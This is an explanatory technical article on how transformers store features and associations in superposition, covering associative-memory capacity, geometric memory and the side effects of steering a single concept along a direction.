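# Associative memory and superposition in transformers: why single concepts are hard to target

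## Concepts, dimensions and directions inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. As it processes a text, it stores what it has computed in long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers use two ideas to describe how these vectors hold information. An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored output vector when multiplied by the matching input vector. Superposition is the storage of more features of the input than a vector has numbers, so the features have to share those numbers. Both ideas matter to anyone who wants to strengthen or weaken a single concept in a model, such as French text or gender bias, without changing the rest.

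### The path of a token

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Solar Open 2, a fair example of current sizes, has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026). An embedding matrix assigns each of them a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model then keeps one running vector of that length at every token position. This is called the residual stream, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory. Each of the 48 layers computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

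A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of heads (64 in Solar Open 2), which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats as independent. A head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix W_V to get a shorter value vector, which has 128 numbers in Solar Open 2. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions. Each position's weight depends on how well a key vector computed there matches a query vector computed at the current position. The head then multiplies the average by a matrix W_O, which restores the full length, and adds the result to the stream.

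The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It computes a = g(W_in x) from the stream vector x and adds W_out a to the stream. The function g acts on each entry of W_in x individually. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Solar Open 2 divides the feed-forward part into many "experts" and runs only some of them for any one token.

Attention heads and feed-forward layers both begin and end with a matrix multiplication. The simplest way to extract a quantity from the stream, a vector with 4,096 coordinates (or dimensions), is to take a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is the inner product of the vector with a list of weights. Each row of W_in is one such list and measures one quantity in the stream. Each column of W_out is a vector that is added to the stream, scaled by the corresponding entry of a. The matrices also convert between the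 length of the stream and the lengths of the vectors used inside heads and feed-forward layers.

The residual stream is the bottleneck in this design. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many internal numbers as the stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many across the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model. The unembedding matrix is a simpler example. In Solar Open 2, it scores 196,608 tokens from 4,096 numbers, or 48 tokens per dimension. Some newer designs widen the channel by using several parallel residual streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines such transformers and notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

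### Features, directions and neurons

A concept is a property that a person would recognise and name. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and it may or may not match a human concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the board game Othello. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took a small model that had learned from records of Othello games and fitted probes to its activations, the numbers inside the running network. A probe is a measurement whose weights a researcher tunes on labelled examples. Linear probes for black against white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate in the fourth of seven layers. The model's feature was therefore who owned a stone, rather than the stone's colour.

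Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively preferred the one that defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large model would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing.

The remaining vocabulary is mostly geometric. When a feature i is present with value f_i, the model adds a vector w_i, the feature direction, to its activations, scaled by f_i. The whole activation vector is then

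h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A readout is an inner product that a later part of the model, or a researcher, uses to measure a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a readout along a vector v_i into three terms: the signal, ⟨v_i, w_i⟩f_i; crosstalk, also called interference, which is the sum of ⟨v_i, w_j⟩f_j over all the other features j; and a remainder that covers noise and whatever the features leave out. Crosstalk is zero when v_i is orthogonal to every other feature's direction w_j.

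A neuron is a coordinate in a layer whose activation function acts on each number separately, as in the middle of a feed-forward layer. The function sets these coordinates apart from other directions, which may encourage features to line up with them. The residual stream has coordinates but no neurons in this sense. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change the model's weights and activations but not its outputs.

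Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first removed a small dependence on coordinates from its normalisation step, and the model's loss hardly changed. If a model's coordinates are arbitrary, each of the d coordinates should hold about 1/√d of a feature's magnitude, or roughly 1/64 when there are 4,096 coordinates.

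Real models deviate from this. In a typical layer of a model that size, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. The three researchers provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no such coordinates in a small model trained with stochastic gradient descent instead. The outliers are thus a side effect of training and give little reason to expect one concept per coordinate.

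### Directions as an assumption

The formula for h is a hypothesis about trained models. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features, including many that people can name, correspond to directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a common formulation, in which activations are sums of interpretable, nearly orthogonal directions, and allows that one human concept may need several of them. The hypothesis has some initial plausibility. Elhage and colleagues argued in the toy-model work that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic, which makes directions the natural format for passing information from one layer to the next.

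The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that every feature is a direction, but there are apparent counterexamples. Several language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and others represent the numbers they are adding as a spiral. The circles are open to dispute because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer could also produce them, as Shi and colleagues point out. The weak version says only that some features are directions. It has plenty of support but is almost impossible to falsify, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also find that much of the literature simply assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear tools.

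The hypothesis can be true whether or not features overlap. For example, a stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold 4,000 features at right angles to one another, which would satisfy the hypothesis without superposition.

### Spread out and overlapping

A space with two coordinates can represent two features, such as French text and mentions of a dog, most simply by giving each feature its own coordinate. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, French lies along (1, 1)/√2 and dogs along (−1, 1)/√2. A passage with French at 3 and dogs at 1 then produces the activations (1.41, 2.83), and neither number is very informative alone. Both coordinates are now polysemantic, meaning that each responds to multiple unrelated features.

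Both concepts are still as easy to read and change as before. The inner product with the French direction is exactly 3, and with the dog direction exactly 1. Adding twice the French direction raises the French readout to 5 and leaves the dog readout at 1. The problem arises only when we change a single coordinate instead. Adding 2 to the first coordinate raises the French readout to 4.41 but also lowers the dog readout to −0.41.

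Shi and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to show why polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Training can produce a similar rotation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. The natural solution uses x + y and x − y, which is again a 45-degree rotation. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that mix the two, even though the network has more neurons than features.

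If we add a third feature, legal text, and space the three directions 120 degrees apart, the inner product of any two is −1/2. Other arrangements change how much each pair overlaps, but none removes the overlap entirely, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. If a passage mentions a dog, at strength 1, and has neither of the other properties, the readouts are 1 for dogs and −0.5 each for French and legal text. A ReLU turns the two negative readouts into zeros, so all three values are correct. Superposition proper means representing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Recovery fails if all three features are present equally, because their vectors cancel to zero and no later layer can tell that passage from one with none of them.

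Adding twice the French direction to the dog passage raises the French readout to 1.5, as intended, but also lowers the dog readout from 1 to 0. A push at right angles to the dog direction would leave the dog readout unchanged, but it would lower the legal readout by exactly as much as it raised the French one. Any push in the plane changes at least two of the three readouts.

Whether that does damage depends on the passage. If the passage contains no legal text, the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero and the side effect never reaches the output. In a French contract, the side effect would reach the output. So a concept being spread over coordinates does not stop anyone who knows its direction from targeting it, but overlap can when the features that share the space are present together.

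The usual term "distributed representation" does not distinguish these cases. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) sets rotation aside as trivial, since it leaves the geometry unchanged, and separates superposition from composition. In composition, a model represents a green square by combining a feature for green with one for square. This also spreads a concept over several directions, but if those directions are orthogonal, each feature can still be adjusted separately.

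### Direct biasing and the two claims

Direct biasing means changing a model's internal process by hand rather than through its prompt or ordinary further training. The smallest such change sets or scales one neuron's activation. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations h while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Weight editing alters the weight matrices, so the change persists for every later input. Steering and weight editing overlap, since adding one fixed vector at every position amounts to changing a layer's bias term.

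*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls linear directions a foundational assumption of steering. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* convincingly rejects a second justification people sometimes give, that the residual stream is linear because layers only add to it. A vector v added to the stream stays in it, but every later layer also recomputes its own contribution from the altered stream using nonlinear normalisation and activation functions, so the eventual change is not a simple function of v. Steering may still work, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

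The case against direct biasing joins two claims:

1. A concept is spread over many dimensions that it shares with other concepts.
2. This makes it unpromising to bias the model's internal process directly, by changing its activations or weights.

The first claim is nearly trivial for the residual stream if read weakly, since even a perfectly separate feature would affect nearly every coordinate. The more important reading is that feature directions overlap enough to cause significant interference. Theory can establish how much overlap is unavoidable for a given number of features and a given width. Researchers can test whether training actually produces such overlap in small networks whose features they chose themselves. In large models the features are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from neurons or with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions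 from a large learned dictionary. The evidence from large models is therefore only as reliable as these estimates.

The second claim is causal, so reading a model's activations cannot settle it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A successful probe shows that information is present, but showing that the output depends on it requires an intervention. The relevant experiments steer one concept and measure both the intended change and off-target effects, meaning unintended changes in behaviour. "Unpromising" also implies a comparison with other methods, so benchmarks that compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks are relevant too.

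We might still be able to steer a model cleanly when its concepts overlap heavily, if the overlapping features seldom occur together. Steering might also fail for a concept that has its own direction, because later layers respond badly to activations unlike those that occurred in training.

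## Theory: how one weight matrix stores many associations

In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described a memory that stores pairs of vectors in a single matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the first vector of a pair, the key, gives something close to the second, the value. Attention uses the same two words in a narrower sense. Researchers now use this model to explain how a transformer's weights can hold far more associations than a layer has dimensions.

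To store a pair, we add its outer product v uᵀ to the matrix. The outer product is itself a matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of v times coordinate b of u. After n pairs the memory is

W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + … + v_n u_nᵀ

Each weight is then a sum of n products, one from every pair, and no weight belongs to a single association. To recall the first value, we multiply W by u₁. This turns every term v_j u_jᵀ into (u_j · u₁) v_j, so if the keys have length 1, the result is

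W u₁ = v₁ + (u₂ · u₁) v₂ + (u₃ · u₁) v₃ + …

Everything after v₁ is crosstalk. It disappears if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys.

The three earlier directions for French text, dogs and legal text, whose inner products with one another are −1/2, make a memory with three keys in two dimensions. If each key's value is its own output coordinate, presenting the French key gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). An input that contains only French thus changes all three outputs, an effect called smearing. The French output is still the highest, so choosing the largest number gives the right answer. Presenting French and dogs together gives (0.5, 0.5, −1). The ranking is again correct, though the French and dogs outputs are at half strength.

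John Hopfield's 1982 network uses the same kind of matrix, with each pattern as its own key, so it can complete a damaged pattern. It has to restore all d coordinates, and it can hold only about 0.14d patterns, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026). A memory that only has to pick the right value from a list can hold many more.

### Ten thousand pairs in a thousand dimensions

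Suppose we store 10,000 key-value pairs of random unit vectors in d = 1,000 dimensions, using a matrix with a million weights. The inner product of two random unit vectors is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.032 here. When we present one key, each of the other 9,999 values enters the output with a coefficient of about that size, positive or negative, and adds about 1/1,000 to the squared length of the crosstalk. The crosstalk therefore has a squared length of about 10, compared with 1 for the signal. The output is mostly noise, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the right value.

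A language model doesn't need the exact vector, though, as long as the right token gets the highest score. We can similarly score each of the 10,000 values by its inner product with the output. The right value scores about 1. The crosstalk has a length of about 3.2 but points in no particular direction, so its component along any one wrong value is only about 3.2/√1,000, or 0.1. Even the highest of the 9,999 wrong scores is typically around 0.45.

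Retrieving every value is harder than retrieving one, because the 10,000 keys produce about 100 million wrong scores, the largest of which is about 0.6. The right scores vary too, by about 0.1, so the lowest is also near 0.6. Retrieval fails only if the same key has an unusually low right score and an unusually high wrong one. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, estimate that the chance of this happening for any key is at most about n² exp(−d²/4n), which is 0.0014 here. So the matrix almost certainly retrieves all 10,000 values, even though crosstalk dominates every vector it returns.

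An association spread over many weights can still be targeted, just as a concept spread over many coordinates can. Subtracting v₁u₁ᵀ changes nearly all of the million weights and erases the first association. It removes only (u₁ · u_j)v₁, a vector of length about 0.03, from the output for any other key u_j. Rank-one fact editing relies on this ability to change one association with little effect on the others.

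### Why capacity grows with the number of weights

When we present u₁, stored pair j adds (u_j · u₁)(v_k · v_j) to the score of a wrong value v_k. Each factor is about 1/√d, so the product is about 1/d, and n such products with random signs add up to about √n/d. This grows as large as the signal only when n reaches d², the number of weights. The squared length of the whole crosstalk vector is n/d, which passes 1 once n exceeds d, the number of dimensions. We therefore lose exact recovery when n is around d, but can still pick the right value out of a list until n approaches d².

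There is a further logarithmic cost, because the right value has to beat the largest of n wrong scores, which is about √(2 log n) times a typical one (using natural logarithms). Setting √n/d × √(2 log n) equal to 1 gives

n log n = d²/2

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this threshold is exact for large memories with random vectors. A matrix that retrieves every pair exists below the threshold but not above it. The plain sum of outer products needs d² to exceed 8n log n, so it holds roughly a quarter as many pairs. To reach the optimum, they store every pair as a plain sum in most of the coordinates, find the few keys whose correct value does not outscore the others by enough, and boost those keys in a small block of reserved coordinates. In 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give about 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix, compared with 1,000 for keys at right angles.

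Giorlandino and colleagues reached the same threshold using statistical physics. In a simplified version of their argument, a random matrix gives the right value the top score with probability 1/n, so it gets all n pairs right with probability about e^(−n log n). Adjusting the d² weights can make all n pairs correct only while n log n stays below some fixed multiple of d², which is why the number of weights limits storage. They also trained such memories and found that matrices of realistic size store somewhat more than the formula for very large ones predicts.

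In a plain sum, the right scores scatter widely, so some have more margin than they need and others have too little. In the best matrix, nearly all of them lie just above the highest wrong score, so a memory close to its limit has little margin left to absorb an added disturbance.

These results assume that each key has its own value. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that capacity may fall to about d when many keys share a value. Suppose our 10,000 random keys share ten values, with 1,000 keys for each. The score of a wrong value now includes the overlaps of 1,000 keys with the one we present. These add up to about √1,000 × 0.032, or 1, which is as large as the signal. Many human concepts have this form. For example, a vast number of different passages count as French text. A linear memory can attach one label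 to so many inputs only if they share a direction, in which case the model has a feature for French.

The theory also gives a reason for vectors to overlap. Nichani and colleagues note that if every token has its own coordinate, the memory stores only d associations, so storing more requires overlap. This makes the stronger reading of the first claim, that feature directions overlap enough to interfere, plausible for any model that must store many associations. But the theorems concern what a matrix can hold, and they don't show whether training fills real matrices this way.

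### Transformer weights as memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues showed in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) that ordinary training produces sums of outer products, at least in a simple case. They trained one matrix between fixed token embeddings and fixed unembedding vectors, using the usual loss for predicting the next token. For every current token z and possible next token k, each step of gradient descent adds the outer product of their vectors. Its weight is proportional to the true probability of k after z minus the model's current probability, so the step strengthens the association when the model's probability is too low and weakens it when it is too high. The trained matrix is therefore a multiple of its random starting values plus a weighted sum of outer products.

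In experiments on Shakespeare's text, the vocabulary was 65 characters, so one matrix could contain up to 4,225 outer products, one for each ordered pair of characters. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the formula for a matrix that predicts the next character from the current one. The weight of each outer product is the logarithm of the probability that the second character in the pair follows the first.

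The proof assumes that the embeddings stay fixed during training, but in real language models they change. Bietti and colleagues also trained a simplified two-layer transformer, with its embeddings and several other matrices frozen, and found that the remaining matrices came to resemble the memories they had designed by hand. This supports their account of how such a network stores pairs, but they tested it under nearly ideal conditions, in a small network with random, frozen embeddings.

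A matrix inside a transformer rarely receives a single key, because the residual stream is a sum. Given the sum of two keys, a linear memory returns both values plus the crosstalk from both keys, since W(u₁ + u₂) = Wu₁ + Wu₂. This is convenient when the keys are independent, but the memory cannot give a combination its own output. If "New" and "York" are both present, it can only add what it stores for "New" to what it stores for "York". Bietti and colleagues conclude that sets of inputs require a nonlinear memory. One ReLU neuron is enough for this example. If it adds the readouts for the two words and subtracts 1, its output is positive only when both are present.

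Feed-forward layers contain this kind of nonlinearity. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each row of W_in as a key and the corresponding column of W_out as its value. The neuron's activation then measures how well the input matches the key, and scales the value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layers in the same way.

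Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to military text that ended in "base" or "bases". In the upper layers, the values were also somewhat related to the keys. A value's highest-scoring token matched the actual next token of the key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The lower layers showed almost no such agreement.

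Two other results are consistent with shared storage. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds of values at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Setting one neuron would thus change one of hundreds of terms in a sum. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, but this is weaker evidence because the patterns come from only the strongest activations and may be related to one another. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated patterns need not involve superposition, as the rotation example showed.

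The nonlinearity also reduces crosstalk. Nichani and colleagues constructed a feed-forward memory whose output is approximately the sum of all stored values, each weighted by a power of the overlap between its key and the presented key. Cubing an overlap of 0.032 reduces it to about 0.00003, while the matching key's overlap stays at 1. With m neurons, the layer can store a number of associations almost proportional to m × d, and hence to its number of weights. When they trained linear and feed-forward memories, the largest number of associations each could store at 99% accuracy grew as predicted.

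Nichani and colleagues extended this to a simple form of factual recall. The input contains a subject such as France and a relation such as "capital" among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can answer every question if either the attention matrices or the feed-forward layer has a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts. The architecture therefore doesn't determine where a fact is stored, and two models with identical behaviour might store it in different places. They also found that a simplified version of the model goes through a stage in training where it uses only the relation, so it answers a question about France's capital with a capital, but not necessarily the right one.

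Allen-Zhu and Li found that larger language models trained on synthetic facts store an amount of information almost proportional to their number of parameters. This result agrees with the theory, though other storage schemes could scale the same way.

Real facts also vary enormously in how often they occur. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti studied an outer-product memory in which a few associations are very common and most are rare. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives their scaling law as

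error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + d^(−c)

Here T is the number of training examples, β describes how quickly frequency falls from common associations to rare ones, and c depends on how strongly the memory weights each association. The first term comes from associations missing from the training data. If β is 2, quadrupling the data halves this term. The second term comes from limited capacity, and more data does not reduce it. If the weights rise with frequency, rare associations have the weakest signals, so crosstalk obscures them first.

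In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied recall in which several context words each give partial information about the answer. In their synthetic task, every token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the context consists mostly of tokens that share most of these concepts with the answer. A one-layer transformer can solve this task by averaging the context with attention and then applying its value matrix as a memory, where the key for each answer is the sum of the embeddings of the tokens most similar to that answer. The value matrices of trained models came close to this design.

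A memory of this kind adds up evidence regardless of what the sentence means, so misleading words should be able to shift its answer. Jiang and colleagues found this effect in several older models. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but after the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" it answers "Chicago". Across 21,919 factual prompts, adding "Do not think of" and a false answer to the start made the models prefer the false answer more often, and repeating the phrase strengthened the effect. Copying may explain some of this, but not all of it, because words merely related to the false answer also worked, such as "France" where the false answer was "French".

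### When overlap carries information

So far we have treated the keys as arbitrary vectors that overlap only by accident. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) argue that trained models often store facts differently. In the associative account, the score that links token x to token y is e_xᵀ W e_y, where the embeddings e_x and e_y are arbitrary and W contains all the knowledge. In a geometric memory, the score in its simplest form is e_x · e_y, and the model has arranged the embeddings so that related tokens lie close together, including tokens that never occurred together in training.

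The main evidence comes from a transformer trained on a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. The model was trained on the individual links and, for 75% of the paths, on naming the first node when given the last. It was then tested on the remaining paths. A lookup memory would have to trace each of these back one link at a time, for up to about ten links, and learning such a chain of lookups from the final answer alone should be extremely hard. Yet the model succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100%. It could do this because the embeddings of nodes on the same path had moved close together, so the model could find the first node by picking the central node's neighbour whose embedding was most similar to that of the last node.

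The model learned the geometry even though it had room for a lookup table. On small graphs, the same architectures could memorise all the links with frozen embeddings. Gradient descent also finds the lookup table first. In one test, this took two steps, while finding the geometry took a hundred or more. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the geometry to gradient descent tending to favour the graph's large-scale structure, but they do not fully explain why the geometry replaces a lookup table that already works.

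Transformers that memorise a graph do not always reflect its geometry in their internal vectors. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers to memorise graphs of 60 nodes and compared distances between the models' internal vectors with distances in the graph. Accuracy was above 99.9% throughout, but the rank correlation between the two distances was only 0.04 on a simple chain of nodes, 0.33 on a graph where every node had three links, and 0.63 on one that combined local links with random long-range ones. Reddy et al. attribute the difference to symmetry, because the task constrains the arrangement of the nodes more when they are less interchangeable.

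They found no geometry on a cycle either, but that result is harder to interpret because the links run one way. The number of steps between two nodes therefore depends on the direction, while the distance between two vectors does not. They report that their conclusions also hold with two-way links. Differences in architecture may explain part of the disagreement with Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who saw a clean geometry only in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Both studies use artificial graphs, and together they suggest that a transformer can mix the two kinds of memory in proportions that depend on the data and the design.

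Crosstalk has different effects in random and geometric memories. With random keys, the terms (u_j · u₁)v_j are noise that largely cancels out. If the model has placed Paris near Lyon, their overlap is large, and the crosstalk from Lyon pushes the output towards answers that suit French cities. This can help the model generalise, so some apparent interference may be knowledge that the model uses. Disturbing one key in a random memory slightly damages thousands of unrelated associations, while in a geometric memory the damage should concentrate on related ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that such dependencies between related associations may limit the editing and removal of knowledge, although they did not test this. They also accept that the associative view is sufficient for unrelated facts.

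Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, apply the idea to facts about subjects. They gave a one-layer transformer 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations, and chose the answers at random. The model learned every fact in 128 dimensions when its embeddings were trainable, but needed at least 512 for 16 relations when they were random and frozen. Each subject's trained embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its answers, one per relation, and the feed-forward layer selected the vector for the queried relation. To check this, they wrote a completely new set of facts into the embeddings without changing the feed-forward layer, and the model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training. The 16 relations and 4,096 possible answers make 65,536 combinations, or 512 for each of the 128 dimensions, but only 16 of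 them are present in any one subject.

When the embeddings were too narrow, at 24 to 48 dimensions, 78 to 84% of the models' errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% by chance. At similar accuracy, such answers made up 84% of errors in a model with trained embeddings and 39% in one with frozen embeddings. We should expect this pattern if the overlaps reflect relations.

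Ravfogel and colleagues also used linear probes to read attributes such as a person's birthplace or occupation from the vector at the subject's last token in five pretrained language models. On a standard set of Wikipedia facts, limited to those the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. As with any probe, these results don't establish whether the models use the information.

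The experimenters tested this directly in the one-layer transformer by altering the hidden vector just enough to replace one of a subject's answers with another, then asking the model about all of that subject's relations. When the model had enough dimensions for its facts, it gave the new answer to the targeted question and mostly kept its old answers to the others. The change worked best when they restricted it to the main directions that the relation used, because the smaller ones added noise. Heavy superposition therefore did not prevent a precise change in this model, where the experimenters knew every relation and could fit a readout for each.

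## Theory: what pushing one concept does to the others

When we steer by adding αv to the activations h, the readout of feature j along a vector r_j becomes

⟨r_j, h + αv⟩ = ⟨r_j, h⟩ + α⟨r_j, v⟩

so it changes by the steering strength times the inner product of the readout vector with v. This is exact for every linear readout at the layer where we add the vector, and the change is the same for every passage. Because a trained model's directions are fixed, a push also disturbs the same features at every token, and its side effects don't average out over a long text.

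To see how large these effects are, let d now be the number of features, 10,000, and m the number of dimensions, 1,000. The figures are original calculations, not published results. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the feature directions are random vectors of length 1 and that each feature's readout vector is its own direction.

### One coordinate or one direction

Suppose French text is one of these features. Each coordinate of its direction is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in size, so adding 1 to a single coordinate moves the French readout by about 0.03, no more than it moves a typical other readout. To raise the French readout by 1, we would have to add about 32 to that coordinate, which would also move a typical other readout by about 1, up or down. Choosing the coordinate where French is largest doesn't help much, because that entry is only about 0.11 and about six other features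 have a larger entry there.

A push of length 1 along the French direction works far better. It moves the French readout by 1 and the others typically by about 0.03, with a maximum of about 0.13. But there are 9,999 other features, and their squared changes add up to about 10, compared with 1 for French, so most of the total change is in features we did not intend to touch.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

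A model could arrange its directions more carefully than at random, but not by enough to change this picture. Any d directions of length 1 in m dimensions satisfy a lower bound that Shi and colleagues give as

Σ ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summing over all i ≠ j

To prove this, we put all the inner products in a d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least d²/m, its value when m eigenvalues equal d/m each. The diagonal contributes d, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

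In the example the bound is 90,000, or 9 per feature, compared with 10 for random directions. When an arrangement reaches the bound, the squared changes in the readouts add up to d/m = 10 for a push of length 1 in any direction. The direction only determines how this total is divided among the features. French's portion is 1 if we push along its direction, which is the maximum, and about 0.001 if we push along one coordinate.

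The Welch bound applies to the pair with the largest overlap instead of the total. At least one pair of directions must have an inner product of size √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more, which is again 0.03 here. The earlier arrangement of French, dogs and legal text at 120 degrees meets both bounds exactly, with a total of 1.5 and an overlap of 1/2 for each pair.

A network may also read a feature along a vector that differs from the feature's direction. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that this lowers the minimum total error of linear readouts from d(d − m)/m to d − m, or from 90,000 to 9,000. But it doesn't make a push more selective. In the arrangements that reach both limits, the error falls because every readout is scaled down to a tenth. A push then moves the target's readout by 0.1 and the others by about 0.003, so their ratio is unchanged.

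### Thresholds and steering strength

Changes of 0.03 would hardly matter if the next layer zeroed out small readouts, as a ReLU with a negative bias does. With a bias of −0.2, for example, it outputs zero for any readout below 0.2. Elhage and colleagues found this important in their toy models, where a negative bias lets the network discard small amounts of noise. But the bias also subtracts 0.2 from every genuine signal.

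If we push along French at strength 1, even the largest crosstalk stays below the threshold, so every absent feature still reads zero. But crosstalk grows with the steering strength, while the threshold is fixed. Crosstalk from an overlap of 0.09 reaches the threshold of 0.2 at strength 2.2, and crosstalk from an overlap of 0.03 reaches it at strength 6.7. The table counts the absent features in the example that the push alone would activate.

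| Steering strength | Overlap that reaches the threshold | Unrelated features activated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.09 | about 20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | about 570 |
| 6.7 | 0.03 | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 0.02 | about 2,600 |

This predicts a usable range of strengths, from 0.2, where French passes the threshold, to about 1.6, where the first unrelated feature does. Above that, the damage grows quickly. The limits in a real model would depend on its overlaps and thresholds, which have to be measured experimentally.

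The threshold does not protect features that are already present. If a passage activates the dog feature at strength 1, the dog readout is well above 0.2, so any push that overlaps with that feature changes the output. Present features also produce crosstalk, which reduces the margin. When k features are present at strength 1, their crosstalk is typically about 0.03 × √k. A push of strength α adds as much crosstalk as α² more of these features, so steering at strength 6.7 adds as much as about 45 unrelated features would.

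*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a usable range of steering strengths without assuming any crosstalk between features. In its simplified model, each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context has a freely trained vector, and one matrix converts this vector into token scores. The paper assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation over contexts with the target concept minus the average over contexts without it.

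Steering then multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. A token's probability rises with the steering strength α only while its M(z) is above the average of M weighted by the model's current token probabilities, which also rises with α. Most tokens' probabilities therefore peak and then decline, until only the tokens with the highest M remain. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, which leaves a range of strengths where the output favours the concept but is not yet limited to a few words.

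The model's average loss on its training text rises by approximately α² times half the variance of M. There is no term proportional to α because perfect training has already minimised the loss. Small pushes therefore raise the loss only slightly, and halving a small α cuts the increase to a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw both the peaks and the U-shaped loss in experiments on eleven language models. None of this requires features to overlap, since making text more French than its context warrants worsens predictions even if French has its own dimension. A usable range of α in a real model is therefore only weak evidence for crosstalk.

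Very strong pushes cause another problem, which does not depend on overlap. Transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. In the example, a passage with 20 features at strength 1 has an activation vector of length about 4.5. A push of 6.7 raises this to about 8, and rescaling then shrinks every feature in the passage to about 55% of its size without the push.

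### Protecting some of the other features

If we know which n readouts must not change, we can remove the part of the push that affects them. We project the French direction onto the span of their n vectors and subtract that projection from it. The remaining vector is orthogonal to all n vectors, so adding it doesn't change those readouts.

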